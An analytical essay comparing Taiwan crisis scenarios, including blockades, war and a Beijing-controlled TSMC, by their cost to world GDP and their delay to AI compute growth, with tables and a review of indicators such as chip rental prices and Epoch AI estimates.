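One crisis over Taiwan could cost the world economy far more than another and still leave AI developers with about the same number of chips. The table compares four cases. The low end of each range of delays assumes that algorithms keep improving at the normal pace, and the high end assumes that algorithmic progress slows in proportion to the slowdown in compute growth.

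| Case | World GDP in the first year | New accelerators | AI delay after one year | Likely state action | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month blockade | No estimate | Almost none for three months | 2 weeks to 3 months | Sanctions, naval escorts, priority orders | Share sales stop, then may resume |
| Year-long blockade | 5.3% loss | About a tenth of plan | 4 to 10 months | Governments allocate chips | More money than chips to buy |
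| War of a few months, Taiwanese production lost for years | 9.6% loss, counting a full year of war | A tenth of plan or less, for years | 4 to 12 months, and growing | Armed forces claim compute; public money for new factories | Panic, then investment in factories elsewhere |
| Settlement that gives Beijing control of Taiwan's chip industry | No estimate; a small gain if tensions ease | Possibly unchanged in total, but Beijing influences who gets them | For American labs, from none to 10 months | Export controls tighten or collapse | Relief, then doubts about supply |

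A three-month blockade would cost 1.3 percent of world GDP if it caused a quarter of Bloomberg's full-year loss, but the losses wouldn't build up evenly, and sanctions could outlast the blockade. Greitens and colleagues consider a conflict of several weeks in which China tries to quarantine Taiwan's ports while American warships escort merchant ships through. They warn that costs could jump, rather than rise smoothly, between such a conflict and a major war.

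The delay to AI would depend on how fast TSMC recovered. Suppose a blockade stopped deliveries for the first three months of a year and algorithms kept improving at the normal pace. AI developers would end the year two weeks behind if deliveries then returned to the planned level, or five weeks behind if all of TSMC's later growth ran three months late.

### Why a war costs nearly twice as much as a blockade

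Bloomberg's war and blockade scenarios both remove all of Taiwan's chips, but the war costs 4.3 percentage points more of world GDP.

The loss of other countries' chips accounts for part of the difference between the war and the blockade. China stops exporting its older chips in the war, but output in any chip-using industry falls by at most 35 percentage points more than in the blockade. Those industries produce 5.3 percent of the world's value added, so the deeper cuts can directly remove at most 1.9 percent of world GDP.

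The remaining points, at least 2.4, must come from those industries' suppliers, lost trade and financial markets. Only the war scenario includes damage to shipping and a complete end to US-China trade. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war would cost Japan 14.7 percent of its GDP and the European Union 10.9 percent, and attributes the heavy losses in East Asia partly to severe shipping disruption.

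Most of this extra damage, such as lost Chinese microcontrollers and Japanese car exports, would make little difference to the supply of accelerators in the first year. Packaging limits how many accelerators manufacturers can complete, and either scenario would leave the world with about a tenth of the packaging it needs.

### When a war would be worse for AI

A war could also cut off South Korea's high-bandwidth memory, which a blockade of Taiwan would not affect. In the first year, losing this memory might make little difference. If manufacturers have enough packaging for only 10 of a planned 100 accelerators, a memory shortage limits production only if more than 90% of the supply is lost. Memory stacks are also small and valuable enough to send by air if the ports close. The Korean plants would matter more in later years, once packaging plants had opened elsewhere.

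Damage to Taiwan's factories would make a much larger difference. *Annexation of Taiwan* (Collins and Erickson, 2024), a study for Rice University's Baker Institute, estimates that replacing lost production lines would take at least two to three years, and more realistically five. New plants would need specialized gases and chemicals as well as Taiwan's skilled workforce. Some of the replacement has since begun in Arizona, though packaging is further behind.

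Suppose again that AI compute would normally grow 3.3-fold a year, and that plants outside Taiwan can supply a tenth of the first year's planned chips. After a one-year blockade, TSMC's deliveries resume from the point where they stopped. After a war, they don't resume for three years, and the other plants deliver the same small number of chips each year.

| | Compute after one year | Compute after three years | AI delay after three years |
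|---|---|---|---|
| One-year blockade, factories intact | 63% below plan | 69% below plan | 5 months |
| War, factories lost | 63% below plan | 95% below plan | 12 months |

The delays assume normal algorithmic progress, so they are probably too short, especially after a war. On the other hand, nobody knows whether compute would have kept growing 3.3-fold a year for three more years, and an emergency program would probably add some capacity before the third year ended. Even so, the two cases have the same effect on AI developers after one year, when the GDP losses differ most clearly, and very different effects later.

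A scenario that costs more GDP could delay AI less. A three-month war that left TSMC's factories standing might cost more GDP than a year-long blockade, because sanctions and closed ports would affect so many industries. But if TSMC resumed production quickly, AI developers would lose much less time than in the blockade.

### If Beijing gained control of TSMC without a war

Bloomberg's most optimistic scenario is a lasting peace between China and Taiwan, with more trade across the strait and lower tariffs between China and the United States. The analysts consider it highly unlikely but estimate that it would bring a modest GDP gain to all three economies. They didn't model full unification, but they note that if China took control of Taiwan's chip industry, Washington might extend its export controls to the island.

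Collins and Erickson describe how Beijing might gain that control. China would quarantine Taiwan and offer to end the quarantine if Chinese state-controlled companies received a controlling stake in TSMC. Taiwan would remain nominally sovereign, and the factories and engineers would be unharmed. Beijing could then sell chips only to foreign companies that accepted its control of Taiwan or shared their technology. It could also reserve the most powerful chips for Chinese companies.

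Suppose Beijing sent Chinese companies 40 percent of the accelerators that other countries would have received. Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China. If China starts with a tenth of the world's compute and would normally get a tenth of the new chips, after a year it would have about 3.5 times as much compute as planned. The rest of the world would have 28 percent less than planned. With normal algorithmic progress, labs outside China would be about six weeks behind plan, and Chinese labs could be five months ahead of theirs.

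The world's total compute would not change, and world GDP might rise slightly because of the extra trade. American labs would still slow down. The pace of the frontier as a whole would depend on whether Chinese labs could use their new chips well enough to take the lead.

Analysts disagree about what would happen to export controls. Collins and Erickson expect American controls to collapse, because allies such as Japan and the Netherlands might refuse to cut off a company their own industries needed. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that Washington might even loosen its controls as part of the bargain, especially if officials didn't expect very powerful AI soon.

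If Washington did the opposite and stopped American companies from having accelerators made in Taiwan, those chips could become as scarce as in a blockade. By the earlier estimate, an accelerator shortage alone would cost roughly 1 percent of world GDP, which might cancel the gain from trade. AI developers would then face the same delay as in a year-long blockade, but the world economy would lose only about a fifth as much.

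### Measures that track AI more directly

Several existing measures would reveal more about AI during a crisis than GDP would.

| Measure | Who publishes it | When it would register a blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Rental prices | S&P Global and other price services | Within days |
| Capital spending | The cloud companies | About a month after each quarter |
| Accelerators delivered | Epoch AI | One to two months after each quarter |
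| Compute held by leading labs | Epoch AI | Up to nine months after the end of the year |
| Packaging capacity outside Taiwan | Companies, plant by plant | Changes over years, so most useful before a crisis |
| Capability indices | Epoch AI | Perhaps a year after the blockade began |

Accelerator deliveries would be the best single measure if analysts counted computing power instead of chips. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but Epoch AI estimates that their combined computing power doubled. Prices would rise in a blockade, so dividing Nvidia's revenue by last year's price would overcount chips. The count also wouldn't show the disruption in the first two months, when chips already packaged would still be arriving.

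Chip rental prices move fastest. In December 2026, S&P Global began publishing 16 daily prices for four Nvidia chips, according to *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026). The prices cover on-demand rentals and cheaper ones that the owner can interrupt, and are quoted by the hour of chip time and by the amount of text a model produces.

But measures of rental prices can differ even in calm times. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that the median advertised price in mid-October was $3.53, 29 percent higher than an index of transactions. Phillips's *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026) reports that chip rents and the prices of AI models' output moved in opposite directions during the year, although investors treat both as signs of demand. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling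 Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. Rents could also fall in the first weeks of a blockade if a panic reduced demand before missing deliveries reduced supply.

Capital spending figures come from audited companies and are easy to compare, but plans change quickly. In May, CNAS (2026) put the 2026 plans of five large American companies at almost $700 billion, more than $100 billion below a later projection. Chip deliveries could also fall without reducing spending if chip prices rise.

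The compute available to labs is closer than GDP to what matters for frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five leading labs had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, but the ranges are wide. The estimate for Google DeepMind is 1.6 million, with a 90 percent range of 1 million to 2.5 million, so a 30 percent loss from 1.6 million would still leave the lab within that range. Epoch AI published these end-of-2025 figures in September, more than eight months later.

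Data on who owns the chips would be a poor substitute because they don't show who uses them. Epoch AI estimates that five cloud companies owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented most of theirs. If Microsoft took chips back from OpenAI to serve its own customers, the ownership figures wouldn't change.

Packaging capacity outside Taiwan would be the most useful figure before a crisis, because it largely determines how many accelerators the world could make without Taiwan. No one seems to publish a regular count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks how much packaging the main chip designers used, but only up to the end of 2025. Analysts have to piece together the rest from company announcements, which can include plants years before they package anything.

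Capability indices measure AI progress directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the six-week delay expected half a year into a blockade would equal about 1.6 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. The 90 percent range for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, spans almost five points.

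By the end of the year the gap would be about four points. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks that AI agents could complete. With a four-point gap, agents could therefore complete tasks only a little over half as long as they otherwise would. However, developers can train models to do well on particular tests, and scores shift slightly whenever Epoch AI adds new results.

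### What GDP estimates can still reveal about AI

GDP loss is most useful for judging the effect on AI where AI developers depend on the rest of the economy. A deep recession would reduce the advertising and cloud revenue that pays for many data centers, and outside investors would have less to spend. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) rated the loss of investment from the Gulf states as the most likely way for a long war to hurt AI, because those investors depend on oil and gas income. But it put Gulf investment in AI at tens of billions of dollars a year, compared with total industry capital spending that might soon exceed $1 trillion.

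GDP estimates also reflect the supply of equipment other than chips. Bloomberg's model includes lost output of electrical equipment and machinery, and data centers need transformers, backup generators and cooling systems from those industries. AI companies could manage without much of this equipment for a year because they would have few new accelerators to install, but a shortage could slow them down once chip deliveries resumed.

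The political effect of a large GDP loss is harder to predict. Bloomberg's analysts expect a real blockade to last well under a year, partly because of the economic damage. If so, a higher estimate of the annual GDP loss might be a reason to expect a shorter blockade and therefore a shorter delay to AI.

Economic pressure could also push governments toward a settlement on Beijing's terms. Kenneth Griffin, who runs the hedge fund Citadel, said in 2022 that losing Taiwan's chips would cost the United States 5 to 10 percent of its GDP. Collins and Erickson expect that a deep recession caused by a chip shortage would hurt American consumers far more than a 50 percent rise in gasoline prices, which would cost the average driver about $1,000 a year. They think companies that needed the chips might press Washington to accommodate China.

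The GDP figures may at least rank Bloomberg's three crisis scenarios in the right order by harm to AI. That harm would probably increase from heightened tension to a blockade, and from a blockade to a war that destroyed Taiwan's factories.

That ranking is much less useful for crises that don't involve chips. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz raised natural gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70 percent, and Taiwan gets 30 to 40 percent of its electricity from gas. But Epoch AI calculated that TSMC's electricity cost only about $3 billion in 2024, less than 3 percent of its revenue. Power prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten the production of AI chips.
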